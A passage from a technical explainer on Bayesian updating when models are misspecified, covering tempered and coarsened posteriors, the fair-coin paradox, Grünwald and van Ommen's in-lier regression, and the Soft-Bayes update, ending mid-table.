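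These conditions are sufficient for the ordinary posterior but not always necessary, so a prior that violates them may still work. Bhattacharya and colleagues show that some condition of this type is needed, using a counterexample that L'Huillier and colleagues attribute to Barron and others (1999). The prior gives positive weight to every KL neighbourhood of the truth. Yet as data accumulate, the ordinary posterior moves all its weight to distributions at a Hellinger distance of √(2−√2), or about 0.77, from the truth. The half-empty rivals to the even spread are exactly this distance from it. Hellinger distance compares the square roots of probabilities and is at most about 1.41 on this scale.

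In the same example, the tempered posterior converges to the truth for any fixed power α below 1, even 0.99. The prior gives the neighbourhood of size ε a probability of at least exp(−C/ε), for some constant C. The theorem requires this probability to be at least exp(−nε²), so ε must be at least of order n^(−1/3), and Bhattacharya and colleagues obtain a rate of n^(−1/3)/(1−α).

The example is a good reason to be cautious about infinite lists of hypotheses with unusual priors, but it does not show that ordinary Bayesian updating fails in everyday models, where the complexity conditions often hold.

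### A limit of the proof when the list omits the truth

For misspecified models, the proof compares hypotheses with the best one on the list instead of the truth. The average tempered likelihood ratio may then grow rather than shrink. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, each flip at power 1 multiplies B's likelihood relative to A's by 1.19 on average, even though B typically loses to A. The average factor is still 1.004 at power 0.5, and it drops below one only at powers under about 0.48.

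This does no harm with two coins, because the law of large numbers already ensures that B loses, but it could matter with an infinite list. Bhattacharya and colleagues prove that the average cannot grow at any power below 1 if the list contains every mixture of its members. The list of A and B does not meet this condition, because mixing three parts A with one part B gives the 60% coin, which is not on the list.

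### Powers close to 0 or 1

The guarantees weaken as the power α approaches 0 or 1. For convex functions, Bhattacharya and colleagues' bound on the squared error is proportional to 1/(α(1−α)), which is 4 at α = 0.5, about 11 at 0.1 and 0.9, and about 101 at 0.99.

When the power α is close to 0, some loss of accuracy is unavoidable because n observations count as only αn, but the older bounds overstate the loss. L'Huillier and colleagues consider a standard prior for unknown smooth functions, where β measures the smoothness of both the prior and the true function. For a small power, Bhattacharya and colleagues' theorem gives an error of order n^(−β/(2β+1)) × α^(−1/2). The newer theorem gives (αn)^(−β/(2β+1)), the error expected from a sample of αn observations. With β = 1, reducing the power from 1 to 0.01 multiplies the older bound by 10 and the newer one by 4.6.

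When the power α is close to 1, the loss depends on which hypotheses are on the list. It is real for the half-empty rivals, whose combined weight relative to the truth takes 100 observations to halve at power 0.99. But for models that meet the complexity conditions, L'Huillier and colleagues prove a bound with no factor of 1/(1−α). For these models, the constant that grows as α approaches 1 comes from the method of proof, and an agent has no reason to avoid a power of 0.99.

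### How wide the posterior is

When the list contains every possible bias of a coin, some wrong hypotheses are so close to the truth that they lose weight arbitrarily slowly. A more useful measure is then the width of the range of biases that still have substantial weight.

Ray and colleagues answer this in their 2026 paper for models with a fixed number of parameters. Their theorem assumes a smooth likelihood with a single best-fitting value and a prior that is positive around the best parameter. If αₙ shrinks towards zero, but more slowly than 1/n, then

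posterior ≈ normal distribution with mean θ̂ and variance V⁻¹/(αₙn)

Here θ̂ is the maximum-likelihood estimate, the parameter value that gives the data the highest probability. For a coin, it is the observed share of heads. V measures how sharply the average log-likelihood curves around the best value. The result also holds for misspecified models and for powers chosen from the data, as long as those powers settle close to a fixed sequence that meets the condition. Earlier work established the same formula for constant powers.

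For coin A, V⁻¹ is 0.21. After 10,000 flips, the posterior standard deviation is 0.46 percentage points at power 1 and 4.6 points at power 1/√n = 0.01. Bayes' rule gives the same 4.6 points after 100 flips.

Ray and colleagues also prove that the condition on αₙ is necessary. If αₙn converges to a constant, the posterior in a wide class of standard models approaches a distribution of the same type as the prior. For example, if an agent starts with equal weight on every bias and uses a power of 10/n, its posterior after more and more tosses of coin A approaches the one a Bayesian would have after only 7 heads and 3 tails.

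The variance is proportional to 1/α, so intervals are wider by a factor of 1/√α. (Yang and Pati give the factor as 1/α, but that is the factor for the variance.) At power 0.25, a 95% interval is twice as wide as the Bayesian one. If the model is right, L'Huillier and colleagues' formula implies that this wider interval contains the true value 99.99% of the time, so the agent is much less certain than the data justify.

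The extra width can help when the ordinary posterior is centred in the wrong place. L'Huillier and colleagues construct a case in which the agent estimates an average from a histogram with too few bars. The ordinary intervals contain the true value less often than they should, and in some versions almost never. If the power shrinks at a suitable rate, the intervals are wide enough to include it.

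### Where the centre of the posterior lies

At a constant power, tempering has almost no effect on the centre in large samples. Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2023), in *Asymptotics for power posterior mean estimation*, prove that the posterior mean is then asymptotically equivalent to the maximum-likelihood estimate. Their 2026 paper shows that a shrinking power can break this equivalence even while the posterior is still approximately normal:

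posterior mean − θ̂ = a term of order 1/(αₙn)

The maximum-likelihood estimate has its own sampling error, of order 1/√n. The gap is negligible by comparison only if αₙ shrinks more slowly than 1/√n.

The coin example illustrates the threshold. With equal prior weight on every bias and 70% heads in the data, the posterior mean is 0.4/(αn + 2) below 0.7. The table divides this gap by the standard error of the observed share of heads.

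| Power | 10,000 flips | 1,000,000 flips |
|---|---|---|
| n^(−1/4) | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| n^(−1/2) | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| n^(−3/4) | 7.3 | 26 |

When the power is proportional to n^(−3/4), the posterior mean still approaches 70%, but so slowly that the prior's effect keeps growing relative to the sampling error. Ray and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of logistic regression, a model for yes-or-no outcomes, with three coefficients. The gap between the posterior mean and the maximum-likelihood estimate, multiplied by √n, vanished when the power was proportional to n^(−1/4), stayed about constant at n^(−1/2), and grew without limit at n^(−3/4).

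The threshold matters when correcting the overly wide intervals. L'Huillier and colleagues propose shrinking each interval around its centre by a factor of √α, which works only if the centre is accurate enough. They tested this by estimating a weighted average of an unknown function from noisy data with n = 10,000, so 1/√n was 0.01. At a power of about 0.03, the tempered 95% intervals were four times as long as the ordinary ones, and the correction restored both the ordinary length and 95% coverage. At a power of about 0.003, the tempered intervals were 43 times as long and always contained the true value, but after correction they had the right length and never contained it.

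## Does tempering help when every hypothesis is wrong?

Tempering helps most when several wrong hypotheses fit the data about equally well, because Bayes' rule can then make an agent certain of one of them by chance. Once the weight has settled on a single best hypothesis, using a different fixed power barely changes the forecasts and cannot correct that hypothesis's errors.

### Two equally wrong hypotheses

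Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent considers only A (70% heads) and B (30% heads). The two hypotheses are equally wrong, each with a KL divergence of 0.087 per flip. Each flip moves the log-odds up or down by 0.847, so they follow a random walk with no drift. Their standard deviation grows with the number of flips n as 0.847√n, reaching 26.8 after 1,000 flips.

A surplus of six heads or six tails makes the agent more than 99% sure of one coin. After 1,000 flips, the chance of at least that surplus is 87%. In about half of all runs, the losing coin's weight is below 1 in 10^8, and which coin loses is random. The agent then forecasts heads with a probability of 70% or 30%, although its initial equal weights gave the correct forecast of 50%.

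*The good, the bad, and the ugly* (Yang and Zhu, 2018) calls this the "fair-coin paradox". Its version compares a 40% coin with a 60% coin, so each flip counts for less. The chance that neither coin has more than 99% of the weight is 27% after 1,000 flips and 0.9% after a million. In the limit, the 40% coin has a weight of 0 in half of all data sets and 1 in the other half.

The weights may not settle within a single run either. A random walk of this kind keeps returning to zero, so the hypothesis with the most weight changes repeatedly, at ever longer intervals. *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) had already given an example in which the posterior does not converge in any sense.

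Two hypotheses are rarely wrong by exactly the same amount, but nearly equal errors cause similar trouble. If the choice is between a 42% coin and a 60% coin, the 42% coin is closer to the truth and eventually wins. But Yang and Zhu find that after 1,000 flips, the 60% coin has more than 99% of the weight in 14.8% of data sets. The chance of such a mistake stays above 1% from 36 flips to 11,611. This happens because the two hypotheses err in opposite directions. If the choice is between a 40% coin and a 42% coin, which err in the same direction, the 42% coin wins without this false certainty.

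Yang and Zhu wanted to explain why researchers who use Bayesian methods to reconstruct evolutionary trees often get probabilities close to 100%. The first such analysis gave one tree of the great apes a probability of 0.9999 from only 739 DNA sites. Researchers have also obtained conflicting trees, each with near-certainty, from the same data by changing the assumed model of evolution. Yang and Zhu suggest that competition between almost equally wrong models is a major cause.

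### What tempering does to the random walk

A fixed power α multiplies the log-odds by α, so their standard deviation becomes α × 0.847√n. This delays false certainty but doesn't prevent it. At power 0.1, the agent is about as overconfident after 100,000 flips as a Bayesian is after 1,000. False certainty takes 1/α² times as long to develop, while learning about a real difference takes only 1/α times as long.

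Tempering with a power of 1/√n exactly cancels the growth of the random walk, so the standard deviation of the log-odds stays at 0.847 however long the record gets. In about two thirds of runs, A's weight lies between 30% and 70%, which puts the forecast between 42% and 58%. The agent can still learn, because a real difference between the hypotheses adds to the log-odds in proportion to n, while chance adds only in proportion to √n.

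| Power | Chance of over 99% certainty after 1,000 flips of a fair coin | The same after 100,000 flips | B's typical weight after 1,000 flips of coin A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 99% | 10^−147 |
| 0.1 | 8% | 86% | 2 in 10^15 |
| 1/√n | below 1 in 10 million | below 1 in 10 million | 2 in 100,000 |

Tempering still changes the size of a lead but not which hypothesis has it. Between the 42% coin and the 60% coin, the 60% coin leads after 1,000 flips in about a quarter of data sets, whatever the power, though at power 1/√n its lead is always small.

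Bagged posteriors, a method by Huggins and Miller, can also prevent false certainty. A comment under the blog post *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2024) recommends them. The agent builds many new records by drawing observations at random from the original, with repeats allowed, then applies Bayes' rule to each record and averages the weights. For the fair coin, the number of surplus heads in a redrawn record varies by about √n around the original number. A's average weight is then roughly equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the agent is more than 99% sure of one coin in only about 2% of runs.

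### A regression with too many easy points

In the fair-coin example, neither hypothesis is good. Grünwald and van Ommen built a harder test for Bayes' rule in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*. The hypotheses in their test include a very good one with plenty of prior weight, but the posterior still moves away from it.

In the simplest version, the agent fits a polynomial of any degree from 0 to 50 to a set of points. Grünwald and van Ommen toss a fair coin to generate each point. If it lands heads, they pick a random x between −1 and 1 and draw y from a normal distribution centred on zero. If it lands tails, they put the point at exactly (0, 0).

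The best hypothesis on the list is the flat line y = 0, which gives the correct average at every x and has the smallest KL divergence from the truth. Its only error, shared by every other hypothesis, is that it assumes equal noise everywhere, when the points at (0, 0) have none. These points look harmless because they lie exactly on the right line. Grünwald and van Ommen call them "in-liers" in their longer report from 2014.

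With 100 points, about 50 of them at (0, 0), plain Bayes' rule produces a wiggly curve that predicts badly. As more points arrive, the posterior moves to polynomials of higher and higher degree. A procedure called SafeBayes used the data to pick a power of about 0.4, and raising the likelihood to that power gives good predictions. Plain Bayes' rule also predicts well when given only the points that are not at (0, 0).

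In their main experiment, Grünwald and van Ommen replaced the polynomials with up to 50 separate predictors, only four of which mattered, and averaged the results over 30 runs. When the noise was constant, plain Bayes' rule predicted accurately, found the right number of predictors and correctly estimated the size of its own errors. When half the points were in-liers, plain Bayes' rule did badly on all three measures. The tempered posterior needed about twice as many points as in the constant-noise version to reach the same accuracy, which is reasonable when half the points carry little information.

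Plain Bayes' rule eventually recovered, but it took much longer with 100 available predictors than with 50. Grünwald and van Ommen infer that with unlimited predictors it would never recover, though they do not prove this. Their result is consistent with the standard theory. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) shows that the posterior concentrates near the hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence, but the available theorems of this kind need stronger conditions than when the model is right. Grünwald and van Ommen found that their regression violates one of the weakest known sets of these conditions.

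Grünwald and van Ommen admit that their set-up is "evilly chosen", and anyone who plotted the data would notice that half the points sit on the same spot. But the failure persisted, on a smaller scale, when they added a little noise to the easy points or moved them. It also appeared when the agent always used all 50 predictors instead of choosing among models. One commonly recommended prior prevented the failure when half of the points were easy, but not when the share was a bit higher. They also cite a preliminary report by Rianne de Heide, who found the same pattern in daily maximum temperatures at Seattle airport and in air pollution data from London. Someone who fits ordinary regressions could therefore run into the problem with real data, though these few cases don't show how common it is.

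### How a mixture can beat its best member

An agent can get a good forecast by averaging bad hypotheses. When the coin is fair, A and B alone each have an average log-loss of 0.780 per flip, but an equal mixture of the two forecasts 50% and has a log-loss of 0.693, the lowest possible.

In the regression, half the data lie at (0, 0), so the complicated hypotheses, which are wiggly curves, make similar forecasts there and different ones elsewhere. Averaging them gives a forecast that is narrow at x = 0 and wide elsewhere. The real noise has this pattern too, but no single hypothesis on the list can represent it, so the average achieves a lower log-loss than the flat line.

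A theorem that goes back to Andrew Barron explains why Bayes' rule permits this. Averaged over n observations, the Bayesian forecast's KL divergence from the truth exceeds the best hypothesis's by at most a term of order (log n)/n. An agent can satisfy this bound by putting its weight on the best hypothesis, or by mixing bad hypotheses that together forecast better than the best one does alone.

Grünwald and van Ommen call the second outcome hypercompression, because a lower log-loss corresponds to a shorter encoding of the data. In one run, the Bayesian forecasts had a lower total log-loss than the best hypothesis until about the hundredth data point. By about the ninetieth, their lead was so large that its probability would have been below e^−30, or about 1 in 10^13, if the model and prior had been right. This bound comes from the same inequality that limits the chance of strong evidence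 against a true hypothesis. A lead this large is therefore a useful warning that the model is wrong.

Whether Bayes' rule has failed depends on what the agent wants. Grünwald and van Ommen accept that standard Bayes is fine for an agent who cares only about log-loss. But it gives poor answers to an agent who wants to predict the average y at a given x, or to learn which predictors matter. The same single hypothesis is best under both log-loss and squared error here, but a mixture of hypotheses can score well on one and poorly on the other.

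If the list contains every mixture of its members, no mixture can beat the best hypothesis on it. Otherwise, a low enough power can have the same effect. As an earlier section explained, a tempered posterior is the Bayesian posterior for an altered list, in which the best hypothesis becomes the truth, provided that no hypothesis's altered probabilities add up to more than one. No mixture can then have a lower expected log-loss than the best hypothesis, because nothing forecasts better than the truth. Grünwald and van Ommen show that their regression has a critical power below which the condition on the altered probabilities holds. Lowering the power also makes the posterior concentrate more slowly.

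The same calculation shows why no fixed power stops the random walk. When A and B are used to predict a coin, the critical power is about 0.48 if the coin lands heads 60% of the time, but zero if it is fair. With the fair coin, B's altered probabilities add up to more than one at every positive power (1.09 at power 0.5, for example), so the power has to keep shrinking as the record grows.

### Conditioning on something close to the data

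Miller and Dunson give a reason for a shrinking power. They suppose that the clean data follow the model exactly but the agent sees a slightly corrupted copy. Plain Bayes' rule reweights each hypothesis by the probability it gives to the recorded data, which is the wrong quantity if the clean data were different. A "coarsened" posterior instead uses the probability, under each hypothesis, that the clean data were close to the recorded data.

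For coin flips, the recorded proportions of heads and tails count as close to the clean proportions if the KL divergence between them is below some threshold. The agent doesn't know how much corruption there is, so it gives the threshold an exponential distribution with mean 1/c. A large c means the agent expects little corruption. The power then follows in three steps.

1. If the clean proportions have a divergence of D from the recorded ones, the probability that the threshold exceeds D is exp(−cD).
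2. The agent averages this over all the clean data sets that a hypothesis might produce. Their proportions vary around the hypothesis's own probabilities with a variance of order 1/n. The tolerance for corruption adds a variance of order 1/c.
3. The two variances sum to 1/n + 1/c, which is what a sample of cn/(c + n) clean observations would give. The agent therefore treats n observations as cn/(c + n), so the power is c/(c + n).

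The derivation is well founded when there are finitely many possible outcomes, and Miller and Dunson describe the extension to other data as heuristic. In a short record the power is close to 1 and the agent is nearly Bayesian. In a long one, the data never count as more than c observations. As n grows, the weights approach

weight of h ∝ prior weight of h × exp(−c × KL divergence of h from the truth)

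Every hypothesis with a finite divergence therefore keeps some weight permanently. If c is 10 and the coin is of type A, B's weight levels off at about 3%. If the coin is fair, A and B have the same divergence, and each one's weight approaches 50%. After 1,000 flips, A's weight is typically between 43% and 57%.

If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, B keeps a probability of 16% and the agent's forecast settles at 64% heads. With any fixed power, the forecast would eventually reach 70%. Setting c to 6.5 would give exactly 60%, but the agent would already need to know how often the coin lands heads to choose that value.

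Miller and Dunson test the method on the more realistic question of whether a coin is fair at all. They give half the prior weight to a fair coin and spread the rest evenly over every other bias. They set c = 1,250 to tolerate errors that shift the share of heads by about two percentage points. Suppose the coin is fair but recording errors produce 51% heads in 100,000 flips. By their formulas, plain Bayes' rule gives the fair coin a probability of about 5 in 10 million, while the coarsened posterior gives it 96%. If the share of heads is 56%, well outside the tolerance, the coarsened probability falls to 0.4%.

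They also apply the coarsened posterior to data from two overlapping groups, each with a slightly skewed distribution. The model assumes that each group is normally distributed, and the agent must work out how many groups there are. Under plain Bayes' rule, the estimated number keeps growing with the sample size, because extra groups help to fit the skew. As in the regression, plain Bayes' rule adds complexity to compensate for a small error in the model. The coarsened posterior settles on two groups.

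Miller and Dunson acknowledge the main disadvantage, that the posterior may be wider than the agent would like if the data are cleaner than expected.

### When the power stops mattering

McLatchie and colleagues appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They compare the forecast of a power posterior with that of the single best-fitting hypothesis, using the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two forecasts give to any event. They prove that this distance goes to zero as data accumulate, uniformly over any fixed range of powers that excludes zero and infinity. In a large sample, all powers in such a range therefore give practically the same forecast.

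The proof holds even if the list of hypotheses does not contain the truth, but it relies on two assumptions. The first is that hypotheses close to the best one make similar forecasts. The second, which matters more to the proof, is that the posterior concentrates around a single best hypothesis and the best-fitting estimate converges to it too.

To see how soon this happens, McLatchie and colleagues simulated 1,000 data sets from a normal distribution with an unknown mean, and tried powers from 0.01 to 100. The forecasts were almost equally good at every power above a threshold that fell roughly as 1/√n. Results were similar for two wrong models, one that assumed normal noise when the data had heavier tails, and a regression in which half of the outcomes were unrelated to the predictors. With heavy-tailed data, the forecasts always stayed some distance from the truth, but in large samples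 that distance hardly depended on the power.

In small samples, however, a low power improves the forecasts if the prior happens to be centred on the true value, because the prior is then a better guide than a few observations. With a flat prior and a correct model, the best power for the normal example is exactly 1. Either way, the advantage of the best power disappears as the sample grows.

Suppose the list contains every possible bias of the coin, with equal prior weight, and 70% of the flips are heads. The table shows the agent's forecast probability of heads on the next flip.

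| Power | 10 flips | 100 flips | 1,000 flips | 10,000 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | 69.6% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 0.1 | 56.7% | 66.7% | 69.6% | 70.0% |
| 0.01 | 51.0% | 56.7% | 66.7% | 69.6% |
| 10/(10 + n) | 64.3% | 66.4% | 66.6% | 66.7% |

The three fixed powers all lead to the same forecast, though the lower ones take longer to reach it. The coarsened posterior in the last row stops at 66.7% because the record never counts as more than ten flips.

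McLatchie and colleagues' theorem does not contradict Miller and Dunson, because a fixed power only delays concentration, while coarsening prevents it. The theorem extends to shrinking powers, but only to those that shrink more slowly than (log n)/n. The coarsened power shrinks like 1/n, so the theorem does not cover it. In McLatchie and colleagues' simulations of coarsened posteriors, different values of c still gave different forecasts however large the sample was.

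The theorem also doesn't cover the fair coin, because A and B are equally good and the posterior has no single hypothesis to concentrate on. The power then affects the forecast at every sample size. An agent certain of A loses 0.087 more per flip than one who forecasts 50%. At power 1/√n, the extra loss is at most 0.013 in about two thirds of runs.

In Grünwald and van Ommen's regression, tempering has a large advantage until the posterior concentrates near the best hypothesis, which eventually happens when the number of predictors is finite. The advantage should then fade. The regression that McLatchie and colleagues simulated looks similar, since half of its outcomes were close to zero whatever the predictors were, yet the power soon stopped mattering. This is probably because their model had only five predictors and fixed the noise variance at about twice the best-fitting value. Grünwald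 and van Ommen found that plain Bayes' rule also works well enough despite in-liers when the agent fixes the variance well above its best value.

An agent has little reason to temper if it has plenty of data and only wants forecasts from a small model. The reasons are much stronger when the list of hypotheses is long relative to the data, or when several different hypotheses are nearly tied. The further step of coarsening makes sense if the agent believes the data are slightly corrupted and wants to know which simple hypothesis lies behind them.

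### What a single power cannot correct

Even when the power has no effect on forecasts, it determines how certain the agent is about the parameters. In one situation, the right power corrects this certainty exactly. Yang and Zhu consider an accurate balance whose readings have a variance of 1. The agent wants to know whether the balance reads too high or too low, and wrongly believes that the variance is 1/9. With a lot of data and a wide prior, the agent is more than 99% sure of one answer in 44% of data sets. A power of 1/9 gives the same posterior as knowing the true variance, and the agent is then more than 99% sure in only 2% of data sets.

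Suppose the agent uses two instruments to measure two quantities 100 times each, and assumes a variance of 1 for both. The first instrument does have that variance, but the second has a variance of 4. With a wide prior, the agent's 95% interval for the second quantity contains the true value only 67% of the time. Raising the likelihood to the power 0.25 doubles the width of both intervals. That corrects the second interval but makes the first twice as wide as it should be. Any power between 0.25 and 1 leaves the first interval too wide and the second too narrow.

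Jewson explains that, in general, when the model is wrong, the spread of the posterior doesn't match how much the best-fitting estimates vary from one data set to another. The mismatch can differ between parameters, but raising the likelihood to a power rescales the spread for every parameter by the same factor. Other methods change the shape of the posterior as well as its width. One adjusts the curvature of the log-likelihood, and another replaces the log-likelihood with a formula built from its gradient and an estimate of the gradient's variance.

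Outliers are a different problem, because they move the centre of the posterior. Suppose nine measurements average zero, and a tenth that should also have been near zero is mistyped as 100. With normal noise of variance 1 and a standard normal prior, the estimate is 9.1 at power 1. At power 0.1 it is 5.0 with a standard deviation of 0.7, which is still seven standard deviations from zero. A lower power would bring the estimate closer to zero, but only by discounting the nine good measurements along with the bad one.

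The cause is the log-loss, which grows without limit as the probability of an observation approaches zero. One extreme value can therefore outweigh many ordinary ones, and raising the likelihood to a power scales down all their losses equally. The traditional Bayesian remedy is to assume noise with heavier tails, such as a Student's t distribution, which would put the estimate in this example close to zero. Jewson notes that even these tails are sometimes not heavy enough in regression. The alternative is to replace log-loss with a loss that limits the influence of any one observation, though the agent usually still has to choose a power to go with it.

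## Can an update protect a hypothesis that called the observation impossible?

An update can protect such a hypothesis if the agent moves only part of the way towards the Bayesian weights after each observation. A power posterior doesn't protect it. If an agent considers coins A, B and the two-headed coin C, the first tail rules out C for good at any positive power, even if the tail was a recording error. Replacing the KL penalty with a different one can greatly slow the rate at which a badly fitting hypothesis loses weight, but on its own it can't keep C from being ruled out.

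### Moving part of the way

Orseau and colleagues call their update Soft-Bayes. After each observation, the agent works out the weights that Bayes' rule would give, starting from the current weights, and then sets

new weight = (1 − η) × old weight + η × Bayesian weight

The rate η lies between 0 and 1, and a rate of 1 gives Bayes' rule. (Psychologists use the same formula to describe people who revise their beliefs too cautiously.)

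The formula protects a hypothesis because a Bayesian weight is never negative. The new weight is therefore at least (1 − η) times the old one, so a single observation can remove at most a fraction η of the old weight. (Orseau and colleagues give this maximum as 1 − η in their text, but their formula implies η.) A Bayesian weight is also never above one, so no weight can rise by more than η in one step.

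Suppose A, B and C start with equal weights, and the agent uses a rate of 0.1. Ten heads in a row raise C's weight to 49%, compared with 97% under Bayes' rule. A single tail then lowers it to 44%, whereas Bayes' rule would lower it to zero.

The guarantee requires that the hypothesis start with a positive weight and that at least one hypothesis with positive weight give the observation a probability above zero. Without the second condition, the Bayesian weights are undefined. The guarantee sets no fixed minimum for the hypothesis's weight. Fifty tails in a row would leave C with 0.5% of the weight it had before them.

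An agent who wants to keep Bayes' rule could instead soften the hypotheses in advance, for example by changing C into a coin that lands heads 99% of the time. A tail then favours A over C by only 30 to 1. But if the coin really is two-headed, the softened hypothesis loses 0.01 on every flip. Orseau and colleagues consider this repair for a related update, called exponentiated gradient, which can fail badly when a poor forecaster suddenly becomes a good one. With the best amount of softening, their regret bound grows as n^(3/4) over n observations, compared with √n for Soft-Bayes.

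### Two Bayesian interpretations

Orseau and colleagues interpret Soft-Bayes in two ways. The first is as a slower version of Bayes' rule, which keeps the weights from concentrating too quickly on one promising hypothesis.

The second treats it as exact Bayesian updating on altered hypotheses. Each altered hypothesis forecasts with a weighted average of the original hypothesis's forecast, with weight η, and the agent's own forecast, with weight 1 − η. The idea comes from work on "sleeping experts", in which a forecaster can abstain and so defer to the others, except that here every forecaster partly abstains every time.

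In the example with C, the agent gives tails a probability of 22.6% after ten heads. The altered C gives tails 90% of that, or 20.3%, instead of zero. When the tail arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies C's weight by 20.3/22.6, which is 0.9. The altered hypotheses depend on what the agent currently believes, so they are not ordinary claims about the coin. The usual theorems about Bayesian forecasts still apply to them.

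One of those theorems leads to a regret bound. The agent's total loss exceeds that of any altered hypothesis by at most log(1/prior weight). Because the logarithm is concave, the altered hypothesis's total loss is at most (1 − η) times the agent's loss plus η times the original hypothesis's loss. Combining the two inequalities gives

regret against a single hypothesis ≤ (1/η) × log(1/prior weight)

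At a rate of 0.1, the regret against A over 100 well-mixed flips with 70 heads is about 2.6, below the bound of 6.9.

### How slowly a wrong hypothesis fades

Soft-Bayes can be much slower than a power posterior. To see why, it helps to write the rule as

new weight = old weight × (1 − η + η × r)

where r is the probability that the hypothesis gave to what happened, divided by the probability that the agent gave to it.

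Suppose A is true and B's weight is already small, so the agent's forecast is almost the same as A's. Then r for B is 3/7 after a head and 7/3 after a tail. This ratio averages exactly one, as Turing noticed, so the multiplier 1 − η + ηr also averages one for any rate η.

B's weight still falls in a typical run, because the average logarithm of the multiplier is negative. For small u, log(1 + u) is approximately u − u²/2. Here u is η(r − 1), which averages zero, so only the second term matters:

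average change in the log of B's weight ≈ −(η²/2) × average of (r − 1)²

The average of (r − 1)² for B is 0.762, so the logarithm of B's weight falls by about 0.38η² per flip. Under a power posterior, the fall is proportional to the power, not its square. The table gives exact values for when B's weight is small.

| Rate η, or power α | Fall in the log of B's weight per flip, Soft-Bayes | Flips per tenfold drop, Soft-Bayes | Flips per tenfold drop, power posterior |
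|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.339 | 7 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 0.082 | 28 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 0.0036 | 630 | 68 |
| 0.01 | 0.000038 | 61,000 | 680 |

While B's weight is large, the agent's forecast differs noticeably from A's, and B loses weight faster, at a speed proportional to η. The slower speed applies once B's weight drops below about η/2. After 100 well-mixed flips with 70 heads, B still has about 13% of the weight at a rate of 0.1, compared with 3% under the power posterior at power 0.1.

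The flips have to be well mixed because their order matters slightly. At a rate of 0.5, a head followed by a tail leaves A at 49.6%, while a tail followed by a head leaves it at 50.4%.

The two-headed coin, C, loses weight even more slowly than B. When A is true and C's weight is small, C takes about 310 flips to lose half its weight at a rate of 0.1, even though the first tail proved it false. This is a poor result for an agent who trusts both the record and C's claim that tails are impossible. The protection makes more sense for an agent who suspects that the flip was recorded wrongly or that C's claim was too confident.

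Soft-Bayes also helps with rounding. Waxman, Llorente and Djurić (2025) warn in *Bayesian Ensembling* that a program using Bayesian averaging can settle on the wrong model and never recover, because rounding has reduced the other weights to zero. For coin B, this happens after about 2,200 flips under plain Bayes' rule, but it would take about 200,000 with Soft-Bayes at a rate of 0.1.

### Learning a mixture

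The slow decay is a side effect of Soft-Bayes' useful ability to learn a mixture of hypotheses. Plain Bayes' rule and power posteriors with a fixed power usually end up with a single hypothesis.

Suppose the coin lands heads 60% of the time and the agent considers only A and B. When nearly all the weight is on A, the ratio r for B averages 1.19, but its logarithm averages −0.169. Under Bayes' rule, B keeps losing weight because the average logarithm is negative. At a low rate, the multiplier's logarithm is close to η(r − 1), which is positive on average, so B gains weight. B recovers at any rate below about 0.51.

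The weights then settle around 75% for A and 25% for B, where r averages one for both coins. This mixture gives heads its true probability of 60%. The forecast keeps fluctuating, with a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points at a learning rate of 0.1 and about 1 point at 0.01. The agent does not need to know the true rate of heads in advance, as it does with the coarsened posterior.

Orseau and colleagues prove a regret bound against the best fixed mixture of k hypotheses over n observations:

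regret ≤ 2√(nk log k) + log k

The bound holds for any sequence of observations, provided the agent sets the rate to roughly √(log k/(nk)). Bayes' rule over the single hypotheses cannot match it. If the coin is fair, the best mixture is equal parts A and B. After 10,000 flips, Soft-Bayes is guaranteed to lose at most 236 more than this mixture, while the Bayesian agent typically loses about 840 more. The Bayesian agent's regret grows in proportion to n, while the bound for Soft-Bayes grows only as √n.

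If only m of the k hypotheses ever forecast an observation best, the main term improves to 2√(nm log k). The agent would need to know m to choose the rate, but *Isotuning With Applications To Scale-Free Online Learning* (2021) gives a version that reaches a bound of the same order without tracking m. An agent who doesn't know n in advance has to lower the rate over time. Orseau and colleagues found that their proofs did not carry over directly to a falling rate, so they moved the weights slightly back toward the prior after each step, a form of fixed share.

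They also describe a striking special case. Suppose the agent has only two hypotheses, "always heads" and "always tails". Under Bayes' rule, the first head removes one and the next tail rules out the other, leaving nothing. Soft-Bayes with a rate of 1/(t + 2) at flip t forecasts heads with a probability of

(heads so far + 1) ÷ (flips so far + 2)

This is Laplace's rule of succession, which is also the forecast of a Bayesian who starts with equal weight on every possible bias. Combining two hypotheses that each rule out half of what happens can therefore produce a sensible forecast.

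This example also shows that Bayes' rule can compete with the best mixture if the list contains every mixture. In finance, dividing weight among hypotheses corresponds to dividing money among assets, and Thomas Cover's Universal Portfolio (1991) averages over all possible divisions. *Universal Dynamic Portfolios* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) states that the Universal Portfolio's regret, of order k log n, is the best possible.

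The main advantage of Soft-Bayes over Bayesian updating on all mixtures is that it needs much less computation, though its regret is larger. Zhang and colleagues describe a faster method that also achieves regret of order k log n, but it takes on the order of k²n operations per observation. With 100 hypotheses and 10,000 observations, that is about 100 million operations per observation, while the number for Soft-Bayes is proportional to the 100 hypotheses.

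Statisticians call the search for the best mixture of models "stacking". Waxman and colleagues developed an online version, which can use Soft-Bayes as its update. They tested it on combinations of several kinds of model, including neural networks and models of financial volatility. In every case, online stacking forecast better than Bayesian averaging, which is optimal for forecasting only when one of the models generated the data.

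### Replacing the KL penalty

The second approach goes back to the minimisation that produces the power posterior, where the agent trades expected log-loss against a KL penalty for leaving the prior. A broader family of penalties has the form

sum over hypotheses of prior weight × φ(new weight ÷ prior weight)

where φ is a convex function with φ(1) = 0. Choosing φ(x) = x log x gives the KL divergence. Alquier (2021), in *Non-Exponentially Weighted Aggregation*, derives the weights for a general φ.

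At the minimum, shifting a little weight from one hypothesis to another cannot lower the total. The cost of adding a little weight must therefore be the same for every hypothesis that has any:

total loss + (1/α) × φ′(new weight ÷ prior weight) = constant

Here φ′ is the slope of φ, and α is the rate, which is the power when the penalty is KL. Solving this equation gives a hypothesis's new weight as a function of its total loss. The table shows this function for four penalties, along with B's weight when α = 1 and 70% of the flips are heads. The constant c makes the weights sum to one and differs from row to row.

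| φ(x) | Usual name | New weight ÷ prior weight | B after 100 flips | B after 1,000 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
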